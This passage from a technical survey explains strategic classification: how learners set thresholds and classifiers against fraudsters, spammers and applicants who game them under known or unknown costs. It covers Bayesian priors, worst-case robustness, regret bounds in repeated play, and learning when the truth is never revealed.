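| 60% of the time | play H | play L | −0.524 |
| 75% of the time | either | play L | −0.5 |

A rate of 25 per cent is just enough to deter the attackers who get 2 from H, and 75 per cent also deters those who get 4. The middle row shows the rate chosen by a learner that takes the average value of H, 3.4, and solves the game as if every attacker had that payoff. This learner does worse than one that plans for both types, because 60 per cent deters no more attackers than 25 per cent but causes many more false alarms. The exact prior hardly matters in this example, because the learner should flag at 75 per cent whenever the high-reward type makes up more than half of all attackers, and at 25 per cent whenever it makes up less than half.

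The learner can find its G_i from labelled examples, without knowing how common attacks are, how normal users behave or how likely each type is. The probability that this method finds an exactly optimal strategy approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of examples grows.

The paper demonstrates the method on 284,807 card payments that European cardholders made in September 2013, of which 0.172 per cent were fraudulent. The simulated fraudster gains the amount of the payment, A, if it goes through and nothing if the bank blocks it. Blocking an honest payment costs the bank a fraction ℓ of the amount. The probability that the bank blocks a payment above G is then π = 1 − G / A, so the fraudster expects to gain G from any such payment. When ℓ is 0.006, the bank blocks a payment of €700 about 90 per cent of the time, so G is about €70. When ℓ is 0.074, it blocks the same payment about 10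 per cent of the time, and G is about €630.

These values follow from a trade-off. Lowering G by €1 saves the bank €1 per fraud but adds ℓ euros in false alarms for each honest payment above G. The bank should therefore stop lowering G when the share of honest payments above it is about 0.00172 / ℓ, which is 29 per cent in the first case and 2.3 per cent in the second.

The simulation has only one type of fraudster, whose payoffs the bank knows, and it replaces the recorded frauds with attackers who respond optimally. It therefore illustrates the calculation but doesn't show how much a prior over payoffs helps against real fraud. The model also assumes that the bank knows exactly what every type of fraudster would gain or lose from each attack, so the bank is uncertain only about which type it faces.

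### Simulating the attacker's decision

A Bayesian game also assumes that both players know the prior. Fraudsters would have to know what probability the bank assigns to each kind of fraudster, as well as how honest customers behave. Naveiro and colleagues regard such common knowledge as unrealistic in security, where opponents don't share information about their aims and beliefs. They use adversarial risk analysis, a method for advising only one player, here the learner. The learner treats the attacker's choice as a random event and works out its probabilities by imagining how the attacker would decide.

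They keep the setting of Dalvi and colleagues, but their learner has to estimate the probability that a spammer would turn an original message x into the message x′ that arrived. It does this by simulation:

- It draws a possible set of payoffs for the spammer, including the cost of each change.
- It draws a possible belief of the spammer's about how likely the filter is to block each version of the message.
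- It finds the change that would be best for a spammer with those payoffs and beliefs.
- It repeats these steps many times and counts how often each change comes out best.

The learner then adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages that could have become x′, weighting each by the simulated probability of that change. If the learner knew the spammer's payoffs and beliefs exactly, every weight would be 0 or 1, as in Dalvi and colleagues' formula.

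Intermediate weights can fix the earlier filter's worst fault, which was letting through blatant, undisguised spam. Suppose such a message needs five extra words to get past naive Bayes, at a cost of 1 each, and the learner thinks delivery is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 20, instead of exactly 20. In a quarter of the draws, delivery is worth less than 5 and the spammer sends the message unaltered, so the message keeps at least a quarter of its original probability given spam. If the odds of spam were 1,000 to 1 before the correction, they are still at least 250 to 1. A filter with a penalty of 10 for false alarms blocks messages at 5.5 to 1, so it would easily block this one, but a filter with a penalty of 1,000 might not.

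To get this benefit, the learner must make many more judgements. It needs a distribution over the spammer's payoffs and another over the spammer's beliefs about the filter. Those beliefs should depend in turn on what the spammer thinks the learner believes, and so on without end. An equilibrium stops this regress by requiring each side's expectations to be correct. Adversarial risk analysis stops it after one step by having the learner state a distribution, which is practical but makes the result depend on the distribution chosen. The method also gives the best reply to the attacker the learner imagines, so it offers no guarantee against spammers who discover the new rule and adapt to it.

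### How much damage one wrong cost can do

*One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2024) studies a learner who has no reliable prior and only one chance to choose a classifier. Other researchers let the learner discover people's costs over several rounds, but a financial regulator can't try out a series of rules, and experimenting with school tests may be unethical. In Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's model, everyone, good or bad, wants to be accepted, as in Version A.

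The learner uses a linear classifier, which accepts a person with features x if the score β·x is at least 0, where β is a list of weights. (A constant term, omitted here, sets the threshold.) The cost of a change depends on its length, and a cost matrix Σ determines how much a change in each feature counts towards that length. Let u* be the greatest length for which anyone would pay. If the lengths are Euclidean and a unit of feature j costs k_j, the most that anyone can raise their score is

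M = u* × √[ (β₁ / k₁)² + (β₂ / k₂)² + … ].

The square root is the dual norm of β, which counts each weight more heavily the easier its feature is to change. M is the same for everyone, so a learner who knows the cost function can raise the threshold by M and accept exactly the people it would have accepted if nobody had changed anything. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld conclude that, for cost functions of this kind, knowing the function cancels the effect of gaming on accuracy. They think most earlier work therefore assumed away the difficult part of the problem.

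Their main negative result concerns a learner who is slightly wrong about the costs. Take any two costs c₁ and c₂ with different matrices, and any number ε from 0 to ½. There is a population for which:

- under each cost, some classifier makes no errors;
- every classifier that makes no errors under c₁ has an error of ε under c₂;
- every classifier that makes no errors under c₂ has an error of 1 − ε under c₁.

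(The printed theorem has c₂ again at the very end, evidently a misprint, since the proof derives the error under c₁.)

A variant of the threshold example shows how the proof works. Suppose that every bad case has a score of 4.9 and every good case a score of 5.1. With a budget of 2, a threshold of 7 classifies every case correctly, because the good cases can reach it and the bad ones fall just short. If the budget is really 2.3, all the bad cases get in, and if it is 1.7, none of the good cases do. The closer the two groups' scores are, the smaller the error in the budget needed to misclassify a whole group.

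By the theorem, for every pair of costs there is a population in which a small error in the costs ruins the classifier, so nobody can guarantee good results without knowing something about the population. This doesn't imply that such an error will ruin a typical classifier. The damage depends on how many people have scores between the threshold the learner chose and the one it should have chosen. When scores are spread evenly, misjudging the budget by 0.3 leads to a loss of only 3 percentage points.

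Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also analyse a less contrived population, with two equally common classes that each follow a normal distribution with the same spread in all directions. If m is the distance from the centre of each class to the midpoint between them, s the standard deviation and e the distance by which the wrong cost misplaces the boundary, the extra error is

Φ(m/s) − ½ [ Φ((m − e)/s) + Φ((m + e)/s) ],

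where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For m = 2s, the formula gives these total errors:

| Boundary misplaced by | Total error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 3.7% |
| 1 standard deviation | 8.0% |
| 2 standard deviations | 25.0% |
| 4 standard deviations | 48.9% |

Small misplacements do little harm here, because the learner gains on one class most of what it loses on the other. But a small mistake about costs can cause a large misplacement if a feature costs very little to change. A person with a budget of 2 can move a feature by 10 units if each unit costs 0.2, and by 20 if each costs 0.1. The same mistake of 0.1 hardly matters for a feature that costs 2 per unit. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld plot examples where the learner estimates the cost matrix almost perfectly, yet the extra classification error climbs towards 50 percentage points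 as the number of features grows.

A learner that assumes changes are easier than they probably are keeps bad cases out, but it also rejects good cases that could not raise their scores as far as it expected. In Version A, a learner that prepares for a budget of 3 sets the threshold at 8. If the budget is really 1, it rejects all the good cases between 5 and 7, and its error is 20 per cent.

### The worst case over a set of costs

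Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld propose choosing the weights that do best under the worst cost in an uncertainty set. Their learner assumes the worst only about what changes cost people, who still act in their own interests, whereas the minimax learners for images assumed the worst about what the attacker would do. A good applicant still reaches the threshold when doing so is worth the cost, and this benefits the learner.

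As usual, the learner can't minimise the number of errors directly, so it minimises a substitute. For a person with true class y (+1 for good, −1 for bad), the loss is

max(0, 1 − y(β·x + M)).

This treats everyone as if they raised their score by the full amount M, and it is never smaller than the true error. For good cases, however, it isn't convex in the weights, so an algorithm could get stuck at a poor solution. Adding a penalty of λM solves this if λ is at least the share of good cases in the population. The penalty discourages large weights on features that are easy to change. If even one feature were very easy to change, the usual penalty, which treats all features alike, would have to be very strong to have the same effect.

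The uncertainty set gives a range for the cost of changing each feature, and for any weights these ranges imply a range for M. The loss is convex in M, so the worst case is at one end of that range, just as the threshold of 7 in Version A does worst at a budget of 1 or 3. This makes the inner maximum easy to find exactly, so Danskin's theorem applies, although its conditions fail for large neural networks. The learner can therefore improve its weights step by step against the current worst cost. After T steps, its worst-case loss exceeds the minimum by an amount proportional to 1/√T, apart from an error that shrinks as the training data grow. A second algorithm, which uses a fresh sample of the data at each step, converges almost as fast.

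With several features, the learner can adjust their weights as well as the threshold. Suppose one feature costs 2 per unit to change and another costs somewhere between 0.1 and 0.2. With a budget of 2, people can raise the first by 1 unit or the second by 10 to 20. A unit weight on the second feature therefore adds 10 points of uncertainty to final scores, while a unit weight on the first adds none. If the two features are about equally informative, the robust learner will rely mainly on the first.

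The guarantee may still be of little use. In the population with scores of 4.9 and 5.1, suppose the learner knows only that the budget is between 1 and 3. A threshold low enough to admit the good cases at a budget of 1 also admits all the bad ones at a budget of 3. If the two groups are equally large, no fixed threshold guarantees an error below 50 per cent, the same error as rejecting everyone. So guarding against the worst case can fail in the same populations where relying on a single guess about the costs is so dangerous. The guarantee is also relative to the lowest worst-case value of the substitute loss, which can be much higher than the lowest worst-case error.

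Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld describe their focus as "entirely theoretical", so how often this matters for real populations remains open. They also leave open what happens when the true cost lies outside the set, but they conjecture that the guarantee weakens gradually if the problem is smooth enough. It does weaken gradually in Version A, where a true budget of 4 raises the error to 20 per cent at a threshold of 7. But in the population with two scores, an arbitrarily small difference in the budget can let in every bad case at once.

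The learner can reduce this risk by widening the set, but its guarantee then gets worse to cover costs that may never occur. In Version A, extending the range by one point at each end raises the best fixed threshold's guaranteed error from 10 to 20 per cent. A prior avoids this problem, because unlikely costs have little influence on an average. But it requires a probability for each cost, and a learner who gets those wrong has no guarantee. Field estimates of manipulation costs could inform either approach. A few rough estimates might be enough to set the ends of a range, while a prior needs to reflect how often each cost occurs.

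Optimising the average makes sense for a card company that handles millions of payments and faces many kinds of fraudster, since its losses will come close to the average if the prior is right. The uncertainty set suits a one-off decision better, especially if a bad outcome would be hard to reverse.

### Costs that depend on the classifier

Both approaches treat the possible costs as fixed when the learner chooses. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026) point out in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* that the choice can change these costs. When American colleges made admission tests optional during the COVID-19 pandemic, demand for test coaching and its price fell, while families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. A college that changed its criteria again would face applicants with different costs.

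Their model has two stages, with a new group of applicants in each. In the first, the college knows the current costs and announces a linear classifier, whose weights determine the uncertainty set for the second-stage costs. The college learns the actual costs at the start of the second stage and then picks a new classifier. It chooses the first classifier to minimise its first-stage loss plus its second-stage loss under the worst costs in the uncertainty set.

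Alhanouti and colleagues compared this learner with one that ignored the effect of its choice on later costs, using artificial data and data modelled on college admission statistics. The forward-looking learner did somewhat worse in the first stage but had a lower total loss. Part of the improvement came from better preparation for next year's costs. The rest came from influencing those costs through first-stage weights that made later manipulation harder.

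These results depend on the college knowing how its weights affect the range of future costs. The method also works only if that relationship has a particular mathematical form. Alhanouti and colleagues acknowledge that real costs may not follow it, in which case a user would have to approximate. In their model, the college learns the new costs before it chooses again, so it doesn't have to infer them from how applicants behave.

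## Learning the attacker's responses by playing repeatedly

A learner who plays only once has to guess how much people will do to change a classifier's decision, but over many rounds the learner can deploy a classifier, watch what people do and correct the guess.

In Version A of the threshold example, everyone can raise their score. Suppose the learner believes the budget is 2 and sets the threshold at 7. It expects to accept the 50 per cent of cases with a true score above 5, but it accepts 60 per cent. Everyone above 4 must have reached 7, so the budget is 3. The learner moves the threshold to 8 and makes no more mistakes. Because it did not know the budget, it misclassified 10 per cent of cases in one round.

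The calculation works only because the learner already knows, among other things, how true scores are distributed and that everyone has the same budget. Suppose instead that 80 per cent of people have a budget of 2 and the rest have a budget of 7. At a threshold of 7, half of the people with the small budget and everyone with the large one get in, so the total is again 60 per cent. The learner again infers a budget of 3 and raises the threshold to 8. This time its error rises from 10 to 16 per cent, because 7 was already the best fixed threshold. A learner who found out afterwards which cases were good could have avoided this. Most researchers therefore let the learner see the true class after each verdict, and have it estimate how well different classifiers would do instead of deducing anyone's payoffs.

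Chance also slows learning. If only 100 people arrive in a round, the share accepted will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, and the estimated budget by half a point. Making the estimate ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many people. A learner who updates the threshold after every case, using only the number accepted, would make roughly 80 mistakes in the first 10,000 cases and 800 in the first million. The total grows with the square root of the number of cases, so the error rate approaches zero.

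### Two kinds of regret

When people react to the classifier, there are two ways to compare the learner with the best fixed classifier in hindsight. Let h_t be the classifier that the learner deploys in round t, r_t(h) the features that the person in that round would submit in response to h, and ℓ_t(h, x) the loss from applying h to features x. Over T rounds,

ordinary regret = Σ ℓ_t(h_t, r_t(h_t)) − min over h of Σ ℓ_t(h, r_t(h_t))

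Stackelberg regret = Σ ℓ_t(h_t, r_t(h_t)) − min over h of Σ ℓ_t(h, r_t(h)).

Ordinary regret, also called external regret, evaluates the alternative classifier on the features people actually submitted, while Stackelberg regret evaluates it on the features they would have submitted in response to that classifier.

A bad classifier can have zero ordinary regret. Suppose the budget is 3 and the learner always keeps the threshold at 7. Everyone with a true score between 4 and 7 submits exactly 7, and a third of them are bad cases. No other threshold does better on the submitted scores, since a higher one would reject the whole cluster and a lower one would admit no more good cases. The learner's ordinary regret is therefore zero. Its Stackelberg regret is 10 per cent of all cases, because a threshold of 8 would have made no mistakes.

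A learner can't always keep both kinds of regret low. Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019) prove this in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers* with an example that has two classifiers, h and h′, and four kinds of people.

| | People respond to h | People respond to h′ |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of h | 20% | 90% |
| Errors of h′ | 5% | 25% |

The learner should use h, which has an error of 20 per cent once people respond to it, compared with 25 per cent for h′. But h′ would misclassify only 5 per cent of the features people submit in response to h, so a learner that always uses h has an ordinary regret of 15 per cent of the rounds. If the learner switches to h′, people change their features, and h would then misclassify 90 per cent of them. The learner's ordinary regret falls to zero, although the learner makes more mistakes. A learner's ordinary regret grows in proportion to T if it uses h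 in a fixed share of rounds, and its Stackelberg regret grows in proportion to T if it uses h′ in a fixed share. Standard online learning methods, which minimise ordinary regret, can therefore lead the learner to the worse classifier.

### Improving a classifier by trial and error

In Dong and colleagues' model, the learner deploys a linear classifier with weights β in each round and receives one message. Honest senders don't alter their messages. Spammers choose the features x that maximize the score β·x minus the cost of the changes. The original message and the cost function can differ between spammers, and the learner sees neither, only the features of the message it receives and, afterwards, the true class.

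The learner's loss depends on β both directly and through the spammer's response. This can produce local minima, where every small change to β increases the loss although a better classifier exists elsewhere. Dong and colleagues show that every local minimum is the best available if the spammer's cost depends only on the change made, is convex, and rises more than in proportion to the size of the change. For example, if the cost is half the squared distance, a spammer's best response is to add β to the original features. This raises the score from β·x to β·x + ‖β‖², which is convex in β, so the learner's loss is convex too. If the cost rose only in proportion to distance, a spammer who gained from taking one step would gain from taking another, and might never have a reason to stop.

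Once the loss is convex, the learner can improve its weights gradually. An honest message would have been the same under any classifier, so the learner can calculate how a small change in each weight would have affected the loss. It can't do this for spam, because it doesn't know how the spammer would have responded to different weights. Dong and colleagues therefore adapt a method that Flaxman and colleagues published in 2005. The learner deploys its current weights with a small random change, and the resulting losses show, on average, which direction of change reduces the loss.

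The regret bound grows as T^(3/4) if every sender is a spammer, as in Flaxman's method, and as √T if none are, as in ordinary gradient descent. Ignoring constants, the bound on average regret per round after 10,000 rounds is 0.1 with only spammers and 0.01 with none. For a mixture, the bound lies in between and depends on the proportion of spammers.

Dong and colleagues provide the strongest support for the idea that repetition can replace prior knowledge. If the senders come from a fixed population, the learner's average loss approaches that of the Stackelberg leader in the one-shot game, who needs to know everyone's payoffs. But they use the logistic and hinge losses, which are smooth or nearly smooth substitutes for the number of mistakes, and they assume spammers care how high the score is. A spammer who only wants the message delivered would stop at the threshold, and the argument would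 no longer apply.

### Working out what other classifiers would have done

Chen and colleagues study a learner whose loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so a tiny change in the classifier can change the loss from 0 to 1. Each person can move their features by at most δ. The learner knows δ but not the person's payoffs, and it sees only the altered features and the true class.

The learner can infer more from these observations than whether its own classifier was right. The person's true features lie within δ of the submitted ones, and any other features they might have submitted lie within δ of the true ones, so every possible response is within 2δ of what the learner saw. Suppose δ is 1 and someone submits a score of 4. Whatever the threshold, this person would have submitted a score between 2 and 6. Any threshold below 2 would have accepted them and any threshold above 6 would have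 rejected them, so the learner can calculate the loss for those thresholds without trying them. It is uncertain only about thresholds between 2 and 6.

The Grinder algorithm applies this reasoning to linear classifiers with many features. Each submission divides the space of possible classifiers into those that would certainly have accepted the person, those that would certainly have rejected them, and those whose decision the learner can't determine. After many rounds, the space is divided into small regions, and all the classifiers in a region have the same record of estimated losses. The learner picks a region at random, favoring regions with better records, and then picks a classifier inside it.

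The Stackelberg regret of Chen and colleagues' algorithm is at most of order

√( T × log(T × V/v) × log(V/v) ),

where V is the volume of the whole space of classifiers and v that of the smallest region at the end. This is close to √T unless some region becomes extremely small. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, point out that an unfavourable sequence of people can make v so small that the bound grows in proportion to T, in which case it guarantees nothing.

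With repeated play, the learner here doesn't need to know what people want, but it must still know in advance δ, the furthest they will move. In the threshold example, δ is the budget, the one number the learner had to discover.

### Counting mistakes

Other results assume that some rule in a given class makes no mistakes once people have responded to it. The learner tries to find that rule, and researchers count the mistakes it makes along the way. Podimata describes two papers by Ahmadi and colleagues. The 2021 paper adapts the perceptron, a classic method that corrects the weights of a linear classifier after each mistake. The maximum number of mistakes depends on how wide the gap is between good and bad cases before people alter their features, and on how far people can alter them.

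The 2023 paper allows any finite class of rules, H, and describes the possible alterations with a graph that the learner knows. Each point is a possible set of features, and a line joins two points if a person can turn one into the other. The degree Δ is the largest number of other points that a person can reach from a single point.

Without gaming, a learner can use the halving method. It keeps every rule that has been right so far and follows the majority, so each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules. With a thousand rules, it makes at most nine mistakes. When people can move, the halving method may keep making mistakes forever. Suppose a good applicant is at point x and can move to a or b, and three rules remain: one accepts only x, one only a and one only b. The applicant would get in under any of them. But two of the three rules reject each point, so the majority rejects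 the applicant at all three. This mistake doesn't prove any of the rules wrong, so the learner will repeat it whenever such an applicant arrives.

The remedy is to accept a point when a sufficiently large minority of the rules accept it, namely a share of at least 1/(Δ + 2). There are then two kinds of mistake to consider:

- The learner accepts a bad case. The correct rule would have rejected every point that this person could reach, so all the rules that accept the submitted point are wrong. They make up at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the remaining rules.
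- The learner rejects a good case. Each of the Δ + 1 points at most that this person could occupy has the support of less than 1/(Δ + 2) of the rules. More than 1/(Δ + 2) of the rules therefore reject all these points, and they are all wrong.

Either way, each mistake eliminates at least a fraction 1/(Δ + 2), so the learner makes at most about (Δ + 2) ln |H| mistakes. This agrees with the bound of order Δ ln |H| that Podimata reports. With 1,000 rules and four possible moves from each point, the limit is 41 mistakes.

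*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) extends this approach by converting any online learning method into one for strategic people. The learner runs many copies of the method, each with different guesses about where each person would have gone under the correct rule. One copy's guesses are all correct, so it makes no more mistakes than the original method would without gaming. Each time the learner errs, it cuts the copies' total weight by a fraction that depends on how many moves people have, so it can't err many times before the correct copy holds most of the weight.

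Hutton and colleagues show what a learner can gain by choosing at random. Their learner sometimes accepts everyone. Nobody then has a reason to alter anything, so it sees people's true features and can use the graph to work out how every rule would have treated them. Suppose there are n rules. In each round, the learner

- accepts everyone with probability p = √(ln n / T), and afterwards discards every rule that would have made a mistake;
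- otherwise draws one of the remaining rules at random, and shows it to people before they respond.

Suppose a share s of the remaining rules would misclassify the next person. A randomly drawn rule makes a mistake with probability s, but with probability p the learner accepts everyone and eliminates that share. The logarithm of the number of remaining rules therefore falls by at least p × s per round on average. It can fall by at most ln n in total, so the drawn rules make at most (ln n) / p mistakes on average. Accepting everyone adds at most pT more. Since p = √((ln n) / T), both bounds equal √(T ln n), and the expected total is at most 2√(T ln n).

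With 1,000 rules and 10,000 rounds, this randomised learner accepts everyone in about 263 rounds and makes at most 526 mistakes on average. The limit of 526 is worse than 41, but it doesn't depend on Δ, so the randomised method has the better guarantee when people can reach more than about 75 other points.

Often no rule in the class is perfect, so the learner aims for low Stackelberg regret. Ahmadi and colleagues achieved regret of order T^(3/4) × (ln T|H|)^(1/4). Hutton and colleagues reduce this to √(T ln |H|), which is the best possible rate even when nobody games the classifier. For 1,000 rules and 10,000 rounds, leaving out constants, the regret falls from about 2,000 to about 260. The learner must be free to deploy rules from outside the class, such as one that accepts everybody, to achieve this rate. Hutton and colleagues prove that a learner restricted to the class has higher regret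 unless T is at least of order |H|² / ln |H|, which is about 145,000 rounds for 1,000 rules.

### What knowing the possible moves is worth

All these learners are given the graph or the distance δ. Hutton and colleagues report that without this information, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of rules instead of its logarithm. For a class of 1,000 rules, that could mean on the order of 1,000 mistakes instead of 41.

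Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, find an even sharper difference for the minimax learner, which looks for a classifier that correctly labels every altered version of an input. They describe the difference using two measures of how rich a class of rules is.

The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of rules is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. A threshold can accept or reject any single score, but no threshold can accept the lower of two scores and reject the higher, so the class of thresholds has a VC dimension of 1. In ordinary learning from random examples, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

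The Littlestone dimension measures how many mistakes an opponent can force a learner to make. The opponent names a point, waits for the learner's prediction and declares it wrong, as long as some rule in the class still fits all the answers so far. Formally, the dimension is the depth of the largest complete tree of yes-or-no questions in which every path of answers fits some rule. For thresholds on a continuous scale from 0 to 10, it is infinite. The opponent first names 5, and whatever the learner predicts, the true threshold could still be anywhere in one half of the scale. The opponent then names the middle of that half, and can repeat this forever. If the scale has only two decimal places, there are about 1,000 thresholds and the opponent can force at most nine mistakes.

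When the learner knows which changes an attacker can make, a class is learnable if its VC dimension is finite. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved this in 2019 for every possible set of changes, although the learner may need a classifier from outside the class. A learner that doesn't know the possible changes needs some other access to the attacks. In the 2021 paper, the learner can consult a perfect attack oracle, which takes a classifier and a labelled example and either finds an altered version of the example that the classifier gets wrong or confirms that none exists. Even with this oracle, a class is learnable for every possible set of changes only if its Littlestone dimension is finite.

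A learner can therefore learn thresholds if it knows the possible changes, but not if it has only the oracle. Suppose the training data contain a bad case at 0 and a good case at 10, and the attacker can turn each into certain other scores. A learner who knows these scores picks a threshold that separates them. One who doesn't know them proposes 5 and learns from the oracle that the bad case can become 6. It then proposes 8 and learns that the good case can become 7. It proposes 6.5 and learns that the bad case can become 6.6. However many times the learner asks, the remaining interval can still contain an altered score on the wrong side of its threshold. One round was enough in the running example because the learner knew that the budget alone determined every move.

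If the Littlestone dimension is a finite number L, the learner can give each training example to the oracle in turn and correct its classifier after every successful attack. An online learner makes at most L mistakes, so the process must end. Montasser and colleagues show that on the order of L examples and L² oracle calls are enough. Another of their algorithms needs a number of examples that depends on the VC dimension instead, but the number of calls can be exponential in that dimension. In general, any method needs at least about L calls.

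A perfect oracle is rarely available, because checking every alteration of an input usually takes too much computation. Montasser and colleagues therefore also consider a learner who updates its classifier in response to a real attacker. The attacker knows the current classifier and tries to alter each new case. Whenever an attack succeeds, the learner sees the altered input, obtains its true label and updates. If some rule in the class withstands every attack, each success counts as a mistake by an online learner, so at most L attacks can succeed. A filter based on the 1,000 thresholds above would be fooled at most nine times. The smallest number a learner can guarantee may be much lower, since Montasser and colleagues' upper and lower bounds can differ exponentially when the learner already knows what unaltered inputs look like.

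The figure of nine mistakes doesn't contradict the finding that mistakes can grow with the number of rules when the learner doesn't know the possible moves, because a perfect rule has to do different things in the two models. In Montasser and colleagues' model, a perfect rule classifies every altered input correctly, so each mistake gives the learner a point and its correct label. In strategic classification, a perfect rule may accept some good applicants only after they move. A rejected good applicant then shows only that the rule should accept some point within their reach, and a learner who doesn't know the possible moves can't tell which points are within reach.

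### Practising against a model of the attacker

A learner can also repeat the game in simulation. Dasgupta, Collins and McCarrick (2020), in *Playing to Learn Better*, give the learner several text classifiers, each trained to withstand attacks of a different strength. The stronger ones cost more to train and use, so the learner would like to save them for strong attacks, but it can't see how heavily someone has altered a text. It assigns a probability to each strength of attack and chooses the classifier that maximises

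probability of a correct answer × its value − cost of the classifier,

averaged over those probabilities. Suppose that a correct answer is worth 1, and that a hardened classifier costs 0.1 more than a plain one, does equally well on clean text and is right 50 percentage points more often on attacked text. It is then worth using if more than a fifth of texts are attacks.

To estimate these probabilities, the learner plays many rounds against a simulated adversary. It explores possible sequences of moves with a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which tries promising sequences more often than others. Dasgupta and colleagues report that the learner's estimates converged to the adversary's actual mix of attacks, and that the learner lowered its costs without losing accuracy.

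However, the simulation requires both players' values and costs as inputs. The learner doesn't have to experiment on real users, but the simulation can't correct a mistaken assumption about what attackers want. In this respect, it is closer to the Bayesian games with a prior over attackers than to learning from real responses.

### Learning without true labels

In the first threshold calculation, the learner could infer the budget from the share of people accepted, without having to find out who was good. Research on the "game of coding" applies similar reasoning to a problem in which the truth is never revealed.

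*Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026) describes a data collector that pays outside computers for a calculation it can't do itself. In the simplest case, two computers each report a number. One is honest, and its report is within a distance Δ of the truth. An adversary controls the other and can report anything. The collector accepts the reports if they differ by at most η × Δ, and takes their midpoint as its estimate. The adversary sees η before choosing its report. It wants to make the estimate wrong, but it also wants the collector to accept, because only accepted reports earn a reward.

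Two honest reports never differ by more than 2Δ, but a threshold of 2 makes the collector reject too often. In one example, the collector's payoff is 25 times the acceptance rate minus the mean squared error. A threshold of 2 gives an acceptance rate of 37 per cent and an error of 2.10, for a payoff of 7.15. The best threshold, 6.75, raises the error to 10.07 but also raises the acceptance rate to 81 per cent, for a payoff of 10.1.

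To find the best threshold in this way, the collector must know how the adversary weighs acceptance against error. It could try different thresholds instead, but it cannot measure the error directly because it never learns the true number. *Game of Coding With an Unknown Adversary* (Akbarinodehi, Moradi and Maddah-Ali, 2025) solves this problem by noting that every adversary of this kind wants to cause the largest error it can at its chosen acceptance rate. That maximum depends only on the threshold and the distribution of honest errors, so the collector can calculate it. The collector counts how often it accepts, looks up the corresponding error and works out its own payoff. The learner in the running example converted an acceptance rate into a budget in much the same way.

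The algorithm tries each of a set of evenly spaced thresholds for the same number of rounds, then keeps the best. Halving the permitted shortfall from the optimum requires about twice as many thresholds and four times as many rounds for each, so learning takes about eight times as long. The guarantee covers only the threshold finally chosen, not the losses incurred during learning.

In *Learning from Acceptance*, Akbari Nodehi, Moradi and Maddah-Ali (2026) measure regret over all T rounds. Their algorithm starts with a few thresholds and gives each an uncertainty bonus that shrinks as the collector tries it more often. It always plays the threshold with the highest sum of estimated payoff and bonus, and adds new thresholds in parts of the range that the existing ones no longer represent. If the payoff changes gradually with the threshold, regret grows no faster than T^(2/3), apart from a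 logarithmic factor. The rate improves to about √T if few thresholds are nearly as good as the best.

They tested both algorithms in a simulation with 100,000 rounds, in which the best threshold was 12.72. The grid method spent 45,920 rounds testing 14 thresholds and then settled on 10.62. The new algorithm tried only 11 thresholds over the whole run, and its total regret was 8,853, which is 37 per cent lower than the grid method's 14,059. The comparison somewhat favours the new algorithm, because the grid method was not designed to keep losses low while it explored. The test also involved only one kind of adversary.

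To choose a threshold without knowing the truth, the collector must know how honest errors are distributed and that the adversary always prefers a larger error. If the adversary sometimes reported honestly for no reason, it would cause smaller errors than the collector inferred, and the collector might choose the wrong threshold.

### What learning by playing costs

The learner makes mistakes in the early rounds to gather information. Accepting everyone would give an error of 50 per cent in Version A, and an email provider that did this would deliver all its spam during those rounds. It could probably tolerate that for a small fraction of messages. A bank would lose more by approving every payment, especially if fraudsters noticed when it was doing so. The bounds also weight every mistake equally, although one very large fraud could cost more than all the others together.

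Most of these methods also need the true class after every round. A bank usually hears about a fraudulent payment that it approved, because the customer complains. If it blocks a payment, it may never find out whether the payment was honest. Its records therefore identify many of the frauds it approved but few of the honest payments it blocked. The models of Dong, Chen, Ahmadi, Hutton and their colleagues don't allow for this imbalance.

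Low regret doesn't mean few mistakes either, because regret is measured against the best fixed classifier in the class. In Version B, where only bad cases can move, every fixed rule has an error of at least 20 per cent, so a learner with no Stackelberg regret may still misclassify a fifth of all cases. If the attackers' costs keep changing, even the best fixed rule may be poor, and the learner may do better by continuing to change its classifier.

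All these guarantees also assume that people respond only to the current classifier. This is reasonable for a student who applies to college once, but a spammer sends mail every day and has a reason to influence what the filter learns. Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali list as an open problem the case where an adversary gives misleading early responses to steer the collector towards a bad threshold.

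## Adapting faster than the attacker

The learners discussed so far try to anticipate the attacker by calculation, by caution or by studying earlier responses. A company that receives new data every minute could more simply let attackers move first, then refit its classifier to whatever they send before they change anything again.

### How speed decides who leads

Most models of strategic classification assume that the learner leads and everyone else responds. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue that the order of play depends on how often each side updates.

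If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers have time to tailor their messages to it, so the provider leads. Suppose instead that the provider retrains the filter every couple of hours, while spammers rewrite their messages only once a week. For nearly all of that week, the filter in use is one the provider trained after seeing the current message. A rational spammer would choose the message that does best once the filter has reacted, which makes the spammer the leader. In general, the slower player leads because the other side has time to adjust to each of its choices. Zrnic and colleagues call a learner who updates slowly "proactive" and one who updates quickly "reactive".

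People sometimes plan around an algorithm's reaction. Zrnic and colleagues cite research on ride-sharing drivers who occasionally logged off together so that the pricing algorithm would detect a shortage and raise fares, then logged back on.

Zrnic and colleagues divide time into epochs. The slower player moves once at the start of each epoch, and the faster player then updates many times. The researchers assume only that people's average regret approaches zero as they gain experience, not that people find their best response at once.

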